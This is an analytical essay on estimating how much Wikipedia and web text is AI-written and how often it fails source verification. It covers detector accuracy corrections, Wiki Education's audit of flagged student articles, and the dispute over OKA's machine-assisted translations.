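Accurate human writing can also be suspected of being AI text. ChatGPT often adds a tracking label to the links it supplies, and the label is nearly conclusive evidence that somebody used ChatGPT. But some editors write a sentence themselves and ask a chatbot only to find a source. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience says they were falsely accused of adding AI text to an article they had mostly written. This is one side of an unresolved dispute, but such accusations are likely given the experimental results. Human prose is also becoming more like chatbot prose as people pick up its habits.

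Mistaking accurate human passages for AI text lowers AI's apparent error rate, while blaming AI for old human errors raises it.

### What deletion removes

In August 2025, English Wikipedia adopted rule G15, which lets an administrator, a volunteer with extra powers, delete "unambiguously LLM-generated pages" without the usual discussion. One supporter argued that Wikipedia must be able to delete bogus articles as quickly as people can generate them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*.

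G15 applies only when there is fairly objective evidence that nobody reviewed the text, such as words that a chatbot addressed to its user, references that don't exist or nonsensical citations. A high score from a detector isn't enough, and neither are most of the stylistic cues. These limits protect human writers' work from hasty deletion, but they also mean that the AI text removed under G15 is unusually bad.

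Deletion hides a page and its history from everyone except administrators, so outside researchers can no longer count the sound and faulty claims in it. For example, the Signs page quotes an excerpt from a March 2026 draft about a patent for a water system, but the draft itself is no longer on Wikipedia. The public can read the excerpts that volunteers chose to keep, but not the full set of pages they came from.

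The error rate a later study finds depends on which pages the researcher samples. Suppose editors create 1,000 AI-written pages, 100 of which (10%) are seriously faulty, and administrators delete 50 of the faulty pages and 5 sound ones. A researcher would then find an error rate of about 5% among the surviving pages and about 91% among the deleted ones. The surviving pages resemble the returning planes in Wald's work, because many of the worst cases are missing.

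### Careful editors and the ban

An editor who drafts a paragraph with AI, checks every claim and rewrites it in their own style leaves volunteers almost nothing to notice. That paragraph should count in the denominator of an error rate for AI text, but nobody can count it unless the editor admits to using AI.

Wikipedia's rules give editors who use AI carefully a reason not to disclose it. The March 2026 guideline against AI-written content also covers rewriting with AI, with exceptions for copyediting one's own writing and translating from another Wikipedia. An editor who discloses a carefully checked AI paragraph may therefore be admitting to a violation that would probably have gone unnoticed. Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing even lists an author's disclosure of AI assistance, from an October 2026 draft, among its examples of statements that give AI drafts away. It says that reviewers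 should decline or delete drafts with such statements "without a second thought".

This is an argument from incentives, and testing it would require comparing disclosure before and after the ban. Some editors may disclose more under a clear rule, particularly if an exception covers their use. But if the ban mostly stops careful users from disclosing, the AI text that volunteers can identify will look worse, even if the quality of all AI-assisted text stays the same.

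A ban can also change who uses AI. Le Fil IA reports that Claude sometimes refuses to write a Wikipedia article because of the encyclopedia's rules. People who accept the refusal stop contributing AI text, while those who switch to another model continue. If the people who continue are less careful, the true error rate could rise while the amount of AI text falls. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, is developing Paste Check, a tool that detects text pasted straight from certain chatbots. It may catch many careless users, but it is less likely to catch someone who reworks the text elsewhere first. Estimates from AI detectors have a similar weakness, since a fall in flagged pages could mean that the ban is working or that text from newer models is harder to detect.

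### Why a few vivid cases are so persuasive

Psychologists have found that people tend to judge how common a thing is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit that Tversky and Kahneman named the *availability heuristic* in *Availability* (1973). Readers may therefore use the published cases to estimate the error rate, though they could treat them as examples and leave the rate open.

In one experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names. On some lists 19 famous women appeared with 20 less famous men, and on others the sexes were reversed. Of the 99 people who then judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. They had heard every name, but the famous ones were easier to remember. Likewise, an article about a beetle that cites a study of crabs is easier to remember than a hundred articles with dull, accurate footnotes.

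People may also be less forgiving of software than of other people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which participants could earn money from accurate forecasts. The tasks were to predict how well business students had done from their admissions data or to rank US states by their number of airline passengers. Participants saw forecasts by a statistical model, a person, both or neither, then chose whether their payment would depend on the model's future forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

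Later work supports a narrower version of this result. In *Understanding algorithm aversion* (2017), Prahl and Van Swol found no general preference for human advice over automated advice, but after bad advice, people cut their use of automated advice more sharply than their use of human advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that ordinary people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. Their participants generally hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, which may explain much of the difference.

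In these experiments, participants who received feedback could see exactly how wrong each forecast or numerical estimate was, but errors in written text are often invisible until someone checks a source. People who read lists of AI failures may therefore trust language models too little, while people who use a chatbot every day without checking its sources may trust them too much.

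## How much AI-written text is there to be wrong?

To calculate an error rate for AI-assisted text, we need a count of all such text. Cleanup volunteers can't provide one because they see only what draws their attention. A detector can score every new article, including accurate ones that nobody would question. The share it flags is a first estimate of *prevalence*, the proportion of all texts that are AI-written. This estimate gives only part of the count we need, because detectors make mistakes and are much worse at finding some uses of AI than others.

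### From flags to an estimate

A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of human-written texts that it leaves unflagged. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity misses one AI text in five and wrongly flags one human text in a hundred, so its *false-positive rate* is 1%. Most detectors give each text a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold that the user chooses. Raising the threshold improves specificity but lowers sensitivity.

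The flagged share combines correct flags and false ones:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the share of texts flagged minus the share the detector would flag if every text were human. The denominator is the detector's flag rate on AI text minus its flag rate on human text.

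Suppose a detector with 99% specificity flags 6% of 10,000 new articles, about the share flagged in Wiki Education's check. If its sensitivity is 80%, the prevalence of AI-written articles is (0.06 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or 6.3%. The detector misses 127 of the roughly 633 AI-written articles and wrongly flags 94 human-written ones, so the errors nearly cancel out. If its sensitivity is only 40%, the same 600 flags imply a prevalence of (0.06 − 0.01)/(0.40 − 0.01), or 12.8%.

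The estimate also depends on the specificity. With 6% of articles flagged, the formula gives:

| Specificity | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| 99% | 6.3% | 12.8% |
| 100% | 7.5% | 15% |

At 95% specificity, most of the flags are false. At 90%, the formula gives an impossible negative prevalence. A detector that wrongly flagged 10% of human articles would have flagged about 10% of the total even if none were AI-written. The actual share flagged was lower, so 90% must be too low for these articles.

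Specificity is fairly easy to measure, because researchers can run a detector on text from before ChatGPT. Before Wiki Education adopted Pangram, a commercial detector, Sage Ross ran it on years of student work and found "zero hits from before late 2022", according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026). Even if a detector flags none of 1,000 human texts, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. It might also wrongly flag a larger share of today's human writing than of older writing, since people have picked up some of the chatbots' habits.

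Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires texts that are certainly AI-written and that resemble what people actually post. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tests two commercial detectors on 105 articles from websites that earlier reports had identified as sources of low-quality AI text. If all 105 were AI-written, Pangram missed 31.4% and GPTZero about 30.4%. The counts imply that both detectors missed 23 of the same articles, compared with about 10 if their misses were unrelated. Either the detectors tend to miss the same texts or some of the articles were human-written, in which case their real sensitivity is higher.

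### Estimates for Wikipedia

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) made an early estimate in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*. They ran two AI-text detectors, GPTZero and the open-source Binoculars, on recently created Wikipedia articles. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the first ChatGPT. The detectors flagged over 5% of the new English articles and smaller shares of the new German, French and Italian ones.

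Brooks and colleagues presented their results as lower bounds. If exactly 5% of articles are flagged, subtracting the 1% false-positive rate leaves 4%. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides that 4% by the detector's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. This divisor is never more than 1, so the true prevalence is at least 4% whatever the sensitivity. The prevalence would be 5.1% if the sensitivity were 80% and 10.3% if it were 40%.

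That result describes Wikipedia in 2024, and later figures are much higher. Ellia Lebleu of WikiProject AI Cleanup worked with Pangram's developer on a newer estimate, which Le Fil IA reports. Pangram flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts on English Wikipedia in late 2025 and 15 to 16% in early 2026. Le Fil IA calls these figures a very cautious minimum because Pangram produced no false positives on text from before ChatGPT. If specificity is 100%, prevalence is the flagged share divided by sensitivity, so at a sensitivity of 80%, 20% flagged would mean 25% AI-written.

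The two studies used different detectors, and the later figures include drafts, many of which never become articles, so the studies don't show that AI's share of new articles quadrupled. Suppose half of the new pages are drafts, and Pangram flags 30% of the drafts and 10% of the articles. It would then flag 20% of all new pages, twice the share among the articles that readers see.

Both estimates also cover only new pages, so they leave out AI-written paragraphs that editors add to old articles. The AI-written share of the whole encyclopedia is probably much lower than either estimate, since most of its articles are older than ChatGPT.

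According to Le Fil IA, nobody knows whether the fall from 20% to 15 or 16% reflects less use of AI under Wikipedia's new rules or newer models whose text Pangram does not yet detect. The guideline against AI-written content dates only from March 2026, so it had little time to affect a figure for early 2026. A drop in Pangram's sensitivity could explain the whole change. If a quarter of new pages were AI-written in both periods, a drop in sensitivity from 80% to 62% would lower the flagged share from 20% to 15.5%. Someone could check this by generating Wikipedia-style text with the newer models and measuring how much of it Pangram flags.

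### A corrected estimate for the web

In October 2026, Visokay, Pan and colleagues published a much larger estimate, corrected for detector error, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Their pages came from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, an archive that regularly copies a large part of the public web. The earliest snapshot was from January 2019. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, because detectors are unreliable on very short passages.

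To draw their *stratified* sample of 5.1 million pages, they sorted websites into six tiers by how central they are in the network of links between sites, chose sites from each tier, and then drew pages at random from those sites. A simple random sample would have contained few pages from the most central sites, so they included more of these and then weighted the results to count each tier in proportion to its real share of pages.

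They ran Open Pangram, a freely available relative of the commercial detector, on every page, and Binoculars on the pages containing English. To measure false positives, they used the 30 snapshots from before 2022 as a control. They assumed these contained almost no AI text, so nearly every flag on them would be a mistake.

The control showed that the detector flagged human text much more often than intended. Visokay and colleagues had set Open Pangram's English threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on a standard collection of human texts. On real pages from before 2022, the rate was 4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for pages that combined English with another language. The false flags clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates were triggering the detector.

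The researchers also checked whether some of the flagged pages could have been early AI text. They ran Pangram 4, a newer commercial detector, on 20,100 of the control pages. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of these, about 8%. Pangram 4 flagged only two, neither of them among the 1,593. Without a correction, that 8% would have been counted as AI text in years when the true share was close to zero.

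The correction can raise an estimate as well as lower it. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 20.2% of bilingual pages contained AI text in August 2026. If the false-positive rate was still 28.5%, wrongly flagged human pages alone would have made up about 23% of all bilingual pages, more than the corrected estimate. On pages with no English, the detector's main fault was missing AI text, with a sensitivity of only 36.3% on test texts. At that sensitivity, it would have correctly flagged only about 6% of those pages, while the corrected estimate was 17.0%. A single correction for the whole web would have been wrong for both groups, so the researchers estimated the detectors' sensitivity and specificity separately by language, and specificity also by page length, type of site and position in the link network.

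The researchers gave a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4% for August 2026, meaning the true figure has a 95% chance of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The real uncertainty is probably wider. The web pages had no reliable labels showing which were AI-written, so the researchers had to measure sensitivity on collections of test texts, some of them from 2023-era models. They allowed for some change in sensitivity after 2021 but acknowledge that only their prior assumptions can separate such a change from a change in prevalence. For the same reason, the fall in flagged Wikipedia pages could reflect a drop in either sensitivity or prevalence.

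The second detector, Binoculars, added little. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was between −0.06 and 0.04 across the groups of pages in the fitted model, so it flagged AI pages about as often as human ones. Because the Rogan-Gladen formula divides by this number, which is close to zero, Binoculars alone could not have given a usable estimate. The result therefore depends mostly on Open Pangram. "About a quarter" is still a reasonable summary, and far better than a raw count of flags.

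Prevalence ranged from 11.6% on the most central sites, a group that includes Wikimedia's, to 27.5% on the least central, so the 24% isn't an estimate for Wikipedia. It was 29.5% on .com sites and 5.8% on .gov sites. The 24% covers all the pages in a snapshot, old and new. Visokay and colleagues note that Dolezal and colleagues had already found a share of about 35% among newly archived English-language pages by mid-2025.

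### Light editing and translation

Detectors are better at finding text that a model wrote from scratch than text it only adjusted. *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested them on three jobs that a Wikipedia editor might give a language model: writing the opening paragraph of a new section, summarizing an article for its introduction, and rewording biased text neutrally. The human texts came from Wikipedia, and four language models produced an AI counterpart to each one, so guessing would be right half the time.

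The researchers tested detectors that they had trained on examples of human and AI text, and "zero-shot" detectors, which need no such training. Across all languages and tasks, the trained detectors were right 78% of the time on average and the zero-shot ones 58%. For English, the average accuracies were:

| Editing task | Trained detectors | Zero-shot detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing an article | 90% | 58–62% |
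| Writing a new paragraph | 85% | 55–61% |
| Rewording a paragraph | 77% | 55–60% |
| Rewording a sentence | 61% | 52–56% |

The figures for sentences are low partly because a single sentence gives a detector little text to analyze. A neutral rewording also keeps most of the original. Human editors who had made the English Wikipedia sentences more neutral deleted only 14% of the words and added 7% on average, and the researchers asked the models for similarly small changes.

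Poor accuracy also makes the Rogan-Gladen correction more sensitive to errors in its inputs. When half of the test texts are AI-written, the correction's denominator is twice the accuracy minus 1, which is 0.80 for the trained detectors on summaries but 0.22 on single sentences. If the assumed specificity is off by one percentage point, the estimated prevalence could then shift by more than 4 points for single sentences, compared with a little over 1 point for summaries.

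Quaremba and colleagues did not test Pangram and used models that are now old, so their exact percentages may not apply to Wikipedia today. They also acknowledge having no firm evidence that editors use AI in these ways. Some detectors do well on mixed text. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram flagged 94.2% of 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written together with current models, while Binoculars flagged 34.1%. But the models had produced 77% of the median text, so this result is weak evidence of how well detectors catch a copyedit that changes a few words.

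Translation is another gap. Quaremba and colleagues left it for future work, and *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope. Wikipedia's 2026 guideline still permits AI mainly for some copyediting and translation, the uses that detectors are least suited to counting.

Suppose editors generate 1,000 articles entirely with AI and use AI to copyedit another 1,000. A detector flags 80% of the generated articles and 20% of the copyedited ones, or 1,000 in total. An analyst who knew only the 80% figure and ignored false positives would estimate 1,250 AI-assisted articles instead of 2,000.

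The error rate would be wrong too. If 30% of the generated articles and 5% of the copyedited ones are faulty, then 17.5% of all 2,000 are faulty, but 25% of the flagged ones are. The detector doesn't measure accuracy, but it finds more of the kind of text that is more often wrong. This gives it a selection ratio of about 1.6, much smaller than the 135 in the earlier example of published cases. An error rate among flagged articles can be a fair measure of the error rate in *detectable* AI text, and is misleading only when people apply it to all AI-assisted text.

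### The right total from the wrong texts

Two detectors can give similar estimates of how much text is AI-written while flagging different texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares GPTZero with Pangram on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labeled AI-generated and half human-written. GPTZero classed 108 of the 500 "AI" articles as human and 10 of the 500 "human" articles as AI. At these rates, if Pangram flagged 9% of a large set of such articles, GPTZero would flag 8.9%, but it would class about a fifth of the articles Pangram flagged as human and flag a similar number of others.

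Such differences may hardly matter for an estimate of prevalence, but they matter more to someone who wants to check the flagged articles for errors, because the choice of detector determines which articles get checked. A detector's percentage for a single text is also easy to misread. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* points out that these percentages are software outputs, and that nobody has independently established that they match the proportion of AI text.

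Students can also be flagged for AI text that someone else added. According to Wiki Education, Whitney Lew James, who teaches writing at the University of Notre Dame, found that some flags on students' work came from AI text already in the Wikipedia articles they were editing. Counting these flags would overstate how many students used AI, though the number of flagged articles would still be correct.

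### Prevalence is not an error rate

Even a perfect count of AI-written articles would not show how accurate they are. Suppose that 20% of new articles are AI-written and that 10% of human-written ones are faulty. If 5% of the AI-written articles are faulty, they account for 11% of all faulty new articles. If 50% are faulty, they account for 56%. The share of AI-written articles is the same in both cases, so the only way to tell which case is true is to check the articles.

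Brooks and colleagues found that the articles their detectors flagged were typically of lower quality than others and often promoted their authors or took one side on a controversial topic. This is evidence about what people used AI for in 2024, but it doesn't show how many of the articles' claims were false. Someone who wants to advertise a company may write a one-sided article with or without AI.

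Dividing the number of articles with known errors by an estimate of how many articles are AI-written gives a minimum error rate. Suppose volunteers confirm serious faults in 500 of one month's AI-written articles, and a detector flags 2,000 articles from that month, all correctly. The minimum error rate appears to be 25%. But if the detector missed another 1,000 AI-written articles, the minimum is only 500 out of 3,000, or about 17%. A cautious estimate of how much AI text exists, such as Lebleu's, can therefore make that text look less accurate than the evidence shows.

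## What was found when whole sets of articles were checked?

Wiki Education checked every AI-flagged article its participants had written against its sources, and more than two-thirds failed verification. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a Swiss nonprofit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with language models, says problems have been found in under 1% of its articles. The figures differ so much partly because OKA counted the articles that somebody had complained about, while Wiki Education carried out an *audit*, which is a check of a whole set of outputs, or a sample of it, chosen without regard to known errors.

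### The 178 flagged articles

In the summer of 2025, about half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month checking the 178 articles that the detector Pangram had flagged among 3,078 new ones. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that more than two-thirds of the flagged articles, at least 119, failed verification. Most of the sources were real and sounded relevant, but they didn't contain the information they were cited for. The staff had expected to find citations to sources that didn't exist, because people usually discussed that fault, but only 7% of the flagged articles, or about 12, had any.

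A sentence that fails verification may still be true, since the fact could be in a book that nobody cited. The audit therefore measured how often the sourcing was bad, and the share of false statements could be much lower.

This is much better evidence than a list of examples, because Pangram picked the articles by their wording and the staff counted both passes and failures. Someone compiling a list of errors from the same 178 articles could have published 119 cases of bad sourcing without mentioning the other 59 articles. The audit also showed that most of the badly sourced articles cited real sources. A volunteer who checked only whether each source existed would have approved 93% of the articles.

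The two-thirds figure is a share of articles, so an article with one bad footnote may count the same as an article with thirty. Wiki Education did not publish a count of claims, but it reported that nearly every cited sentence failed in most of the flagged articles. If "most" means just over half, "nearly every" means nine in ten, and the articles had similar numbers of cited sentences, then at least 45% of the cited sentences in the flagged articles failed. This is a rough minimum, but it shows that the typical failure was not one careless footnote in an otherwise sound article.

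### What the audit left out

Wiki Education did not report checking any of the 2,900 articles that Pangram left unflagged. The audit alone therefore can't show whether the same participants' human-written articles would have done better, or what share of all 3,078 articles would have failed. The 119 known failures are about 4% of the total, but the true share could be as high as 98% if every unflagged article would also have failed.

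The staff also knew that every article they opened was probably AI-written, which may have made them look harder for faults. They could have avoided this by mixing in unflagged articles without labelling which were which. Still, they had expected fabricated sources and reported finding few, so they did not simply confirm what they already believed.

Most of the writers were new to Wikipedia, and experienced editors may check a chatbot's work more carefully. Wiki Education's participants are still an important group, because it brings in about 19% of new active editors on the English edition. The AI-written articles date from late 2022 to mid-2025, and Wiki Education warned that its findings might not hold throughout 2026.

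Some later evidence suggests that the main fault has persisted. At a panel in September 2026, Sage Ross of Wiki Education said that today's models can get facts right and find suitable sources, but that AI "usually completely breaks down" when it has to match each claim to the source that supports it. Oliver Wunsch, an art history teacher at Boston College, said he could always find some way in which his students' flagged text failed verification. His experience shows that the problem is still easy to find, but not that it is as common as before, because a text with a single bad footnote would fit his description.

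A more serious objection is that detectors are more likely to catch carelessly pasted text. A student who checks and rewrites a chatbot's draft may escape both the detector and the audit. How much this matters depends on how many AI-assisted articles Pangram missed. The table assumes that all 178 flags were correct and that exactly 119 of the flagged articles failed.

| Share of AI-assisted articles flagged | AI-assisted articles in total | Failure rate if all missed articles were sound | Failure rate if all missed articles were faulty |
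|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 178 | 67% | 67% |
| 87% | 205 | 58% | 71% |
| 50% | 356 | 33% | 83% |
| 25% | 712 | 17% | 92% |

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a test in which Pangram missed 10 to 14% of AI-labeled text. If it missed a similar share of the students' AI-assisted articles, accounting for the objection could lower the failure rate only to about 58%. But if many students reworked their drafts, Pangram may have missed far more, and the failure rate for all AI-assisted articles could be well under half.

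Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth. Wiki Education acknowledged in its July update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), that it has "no good way of assessing" Pangram's false negatives, the AI texts that the detector mistakes for human writing. The two-thirds figure is therefore best read as a failure rate for AI text that Pangram can recognize. That is enough for Wiki Education's purpose, since it uses a flag as a reason to check the sources, not as proof that a student used AI.

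### How often human-written claims fail

Human-written claims on Wikipedia also fail source checks. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), Walden, Ricci and colleagues studied 1,485 English Wikipedia articles about notable people. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to split each sentence into small factual claims and judge how well the evidence supported each one. They found that the cited sources did not support 26.5% of the claims checked in the body of the articles.

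The study did not separate human text from AI text, but most of the text is probably human-written, because the researchers took their subjects from earlier research and articles about well-known people tend to be old. The 26.5% figure is the best available estimate of the human baseline, though it depends on several choices the researchers made.

The researchers checked only sentences that cite a source their software could read on the public web. They note that many articles rely on copyrighted books and paywalled articles, which limits how much anyone can readily verify. Some claims may therefore have failed because their support was on a page the software couldn't see. An editor may also cite a source once for a whole paragraph, which makes it harder to match each claim to its source. But the researchers suspect they would have found even less support if they had included sentences that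 should have a citation but don't.

The model's judgments were about as consistent as people's, but people didn't agree very well. Three of the researchers rated 160 claims, with two ratings for each, and their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Adding the model's ratings raised it to 0.65. Careful readers can evidently disagree about whether a source supports a claim, so a failure rate depends partly on how strict the checker is.

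An older study found a much higher failure rate, but it had selected claims that were likely to fail. Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI*, built a system that scores how well a source supports a claim and searches the web for a better one. They asked people to judge claims for which the system had scored its own suggested source above the one Wikipedia cited. In one of these checks, Wikipedia's source gave no evidence for 41.3% of the claims and only partial evidence for another 18.2%.

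The text came from August 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, so chatbots can't have caused the failures. But taking 41.3% as the failure rate for human-written Wikipedia would be the same mistake as judging language models by a list of their errors.

Wiki Education's two-thirds can't be compared directly with the 26.5% that Walden and colleagues found, because the first is a share of articles and the second is a share of claims. If 26.5% of claims fail independently of one another, an article with ten cited claims has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. If one failed claim were enough to fail an article, nearly all human-written biographies would fail, and the students' AI-written articles would look better than the rest of Wikipedia.

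The rough claim-level estimate allows a fairer comparison. At least 45% of cited sentences failed in the flagged articles, compared with 26.5% of claims in the biographies. The units still differ. A sentence with three claims may count as a failure if only one lacks support, so the human rate would be higher than 26.5% if measured per sentence. The checkers, the subjects and the writers' experience also differed.

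AI text that Pangram recognizes is therefore probably worse sourced than ordinary Wikipedia text, since it would be surprising if nearly every cited sentence failed verification in most of a set of human-written articles. Wiki Education could find out how much worse by having the same staff check some of its participants' unflagged articles, which would also show how well novices do without AI.

### The trend after the audit

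Wiki Education began to intervene at the start of the fall 2025 term. It runs participants' edits through the detector Pangram almost as they make them and automatically emails anyone whose text Pangram flags. It also tells participants, in a training module, never to paste a chatbot's text into Wikipedia.

According to Wiki Education, the share of the student program's work that Pangram flagged rose steadily after ChatGPT's release, peaked in spring 2025 and fell to just above 10% after the interventions began. That is higher than the 6% for the 3,078 articles, partly because those articles covered every term since 2022, including terms when few students used chatbots.

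Of the 6,357 new editors whom Wiki Education supported in fall 2025, 5% had an alert for AI text in a live article. The organization had expected about 25% to add AI text if the earlier trend continued. Most alerts came from practice pages and early exercises, and only 314 of the 1,406 alerts in the second half of 2025 were for live articles.

The timing suggests that the emails and training worked, though there was no comparison group of students without them. Some participants may have learned to disguise AI text instead of avoiding it, since anyone emailed about a flagged exercise learns that a detector checks their work. Wiki Education is concerned about "humanizers", tools that reword AI text so that detectors miss it. The fall in flags is therefore good evidence that participants paste in less AI text that detectors can recognize. It is weaker evidence that they use less AI, and it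 doesn't show whether the remaining AI text is more accurate.

Wiki Education's current routine could provide an up-to-date pass rate for flagged text. When Pangram flags text in a live article, the staff remove it and ask the participant to confirm every claim by quoting the supporting paragraph from the source. They allow the text back if the participant can do this. The July update doesn't give the number who succeed, and that number would leave out any participants with sound text who don't bother to reply.

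In a new exercise, Wiki Education is asking participants to compare text that Pangram flagged in a past participant's work with its source. In a revised peer review, they will also check the claims of a current classmate, whose text will mostly be unflagged. If Wiki Education records the results of both, it will have the human comparison that the 2025 audit lacked, although the checkers would be novices.

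### Few complaints about 10,000 translations

Translation might be safer than writing from scratch, because the original article already has sources. At OKA, a translator chooses an article, gets a draft from a language model, checks it and publishes it from their own account. In April 2026, OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmerman, defended the results in *Ten thousand translated articles*, on Wikimedia's Diff blog. He wrote that people had raised issues such as fabricated citations or broken formatting in "well under 1%" of the 10,000 articles OKA had published. He argued that systematic problems would have led to mass deletions or waves of suspensions, and that neither had happened.

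The share of articles that draw complaints depends on how many are faulty and on how likely people are to notice and report a faulty one:

share reported = share faulty × chance that someone reports a faulty article

The same number of complaints can come from very different shares of faulty articles. If people have correctly reported problems in 0.5% of the articles, then 1% are faulty when people report half of the faulty ones, 5% when they report one in ten, and 25% when they report one in fifty.

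The chance that someone reports an error is probably low. A reader usually has to know both languages to spot a mistranslation, and has to open the source to spot a bad citation. OKA's *Instructions for editors* encourage translators to publish imperfect articles, as long as the information is accurate, because readers and other editors will flag or fix small errors over time. Errors that are fixed silently don't add to the count of complaints. Many pages may not even get these fixes. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automatically generated Wikipedia content, notes that there is no guarantee anyone will edit such content once it is on the site.

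Wikipedia volunteers debated the same point in January and February 2026, in a discussion of OKA preserved in a copy on the search service Kagi (2026). One volunteer said that nobody had systematically checked the translations and that most AI problems the cleanup project found had gone undetected for months or years. Piotr Konieczny, who defended OKA, replied that if problems were unreported, "we cannot even be sure they are real". He was right, but nobody could rule them out either. Another volunteer described a draft whose serious problems several reviewers had missed, and explained that reviewers aren't expected to compare every claim with its source.

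Wiki Education's experience shows that a lack of deletions can be weak evidence that articles are reliable. Its staff found most of the bad sourcing only when they read the sources, because the text usually looked acceptable at first glance. When they proposed deleting some articles as entirely made up, other editors canceled several of the proposals.

The lack of mass deletions is still some evidence in OKA's favor. Suppose there was a 30% chance of mass deletions if serious errors were common and a 5% chance if they were rare. If someone initially thought the two cases equally likely, seeing no mass deletions would lower their probability that serious errors are common from 50% to 42%. The lack of mass deletions would be much stronger evidence against obvious errors, such as pages full of gibberish, because volunteers would almost certainly have noticed those.

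The 10,000 articles in the denominator also got very different amounts of scrutiny. Roughly half of OKA's articles are on the Spanish and Portuguese Wikipedias, while the dispute took place on the English one. In the January discussion, Zimmerman gave a higher total of over 13,000 articles, 4,800 of them in English. If 50 articles drew complaints and all were in English, that would be about 0.4% of the 13,000 but 1% of the English articles.

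Critics of OKA made the opposite mistake. Ilyas Lebleu, also known as Ellia Lebleu, of WikiProject AI Cleanup checked another draft by a translator whose work had already drawn complaints, and the first source Lebleu could check was made up. Lebleu wrote that it "doesn't bode well" when this happens with every translation that is closely reviewed. But volunteers had chosen those translations because something already seemed wrong. In the same discussion, Zimmerman said he was quite sure that people would find more examples if they looked, and that what mattered was how often the problems happened.

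### What OKA's evaluation counted

OKA has better evidence than its count of complaints. In late 2025, with support from Wikimedia CH, the Swiss Wikimedia organization, it studied 119 articles in 10 language pairs and recorded the corrections translators made between the AI draft and the published article. The results clearly support Zimmerman's conclusion that nobody should publish the drafts without review.

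The percentages are easy to misread because they have different denominators:

| Figure | What OKA counted | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| Well under 1% | Articles that people had raised problems with | 10,000 published articles |
| 27% | Text that translators changed before publication | All the AI-generated text in the drafts |
| 74% | Corrections of problems that the AI had introduced | All corrections |
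| 26% | Corrections of weaknesses in the original article | All corrections |
| 5–6% | Errors that changed the original meaning | All errors recorded |

None of these figures is the error rate of OKA's published articles. The 27% measures how much translators changed in drafts that readers never saw, and those changes may have fixed awkward phrasing as well as factual mistakes. The 74% would be the same whether translators had made a hundred corrections or a hundred thousand. The 5 to 6% shows how serious the recorded errors were, but not how common.

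Multiplying the percentages (27% × 74% × 5.5% = 1.1%) doesn't give the share of text with a serious AI error either. The 27% is an amount of text, while the 74% is a share of corrections, and one correction might change a single word or a whole paragraph. Even if the units matched, the result would describe errors that translators had already fixed.

The errors that translators missed affect readers. If translators corrected 100 serious errors and those were 90% of the total, about 11 remained in the published articles. If those 100 were half of the total, another 100 remained. OKA would have recorded the same 100 corrections in both cases. To tell which case was true, a second person who hadn't seen the first translator's corrections would need to check the published articles against the originals and the cited sources.

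The translators in the evaluation may also have worked more slowly than usual. They spent 1,068 hours on the 119 articles, or about 9 hours each. In a job posting quoted by 404 Media, OKA expected 5 to 20 articles a week for up to 40 hours of work, which is 2 to 8 hours per article at full time. The articles in the evaluation may have been longer, and Zimmerman told 404 Media that translators have no fixed quota. But he said that some of the problem cases involved unusually high output for the time spent, so results from slower work may not apply to them.

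OKA tells translators in its instructions that models correctly translate more than 90% of text. This could be consistent with the 27%, since translators also change text that is correct but clumsy. But "90% of text" could refer to words, sentences or paragraphs, and an article with 99% of its words right can still give the wrong year for an election.

### Lebleu's spot check

During the January discussion, Lebleu, a native French speaker, audited the first five articles translated from French in Wikipedia's category of OKA translations, instead of looking for suspicious ones. Lebleu told 404 Media that the errors were not "just a matter of cherry-picked cases".

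| Article | What Lebleu found |
|---|---|
| *16 May 1877 crisis* | Very good translation, but some offline sources swapped without explanation |
| *20,000 Colombian peso note* | Very accurate |
| *1824 Saint-Louis coal mine disaster* | Very good, with a few words changed |
| *1879 French Senate election* | Half of the text absent from the French original; one source cited for pages about unrelated people who died long before the election |
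| *1914 French mobilization* | Unsourced paragraphs carried over and expanded, one sentence contradicted later in the article, and small translation mistakes |

Lebleu concluded that the average OKA translation was "certainly good" but that errors remained, especially text that the sources did not support. Two of the five articles had no notable problems and one had a very serious problem, so both sides of the dispute could find support in these results.

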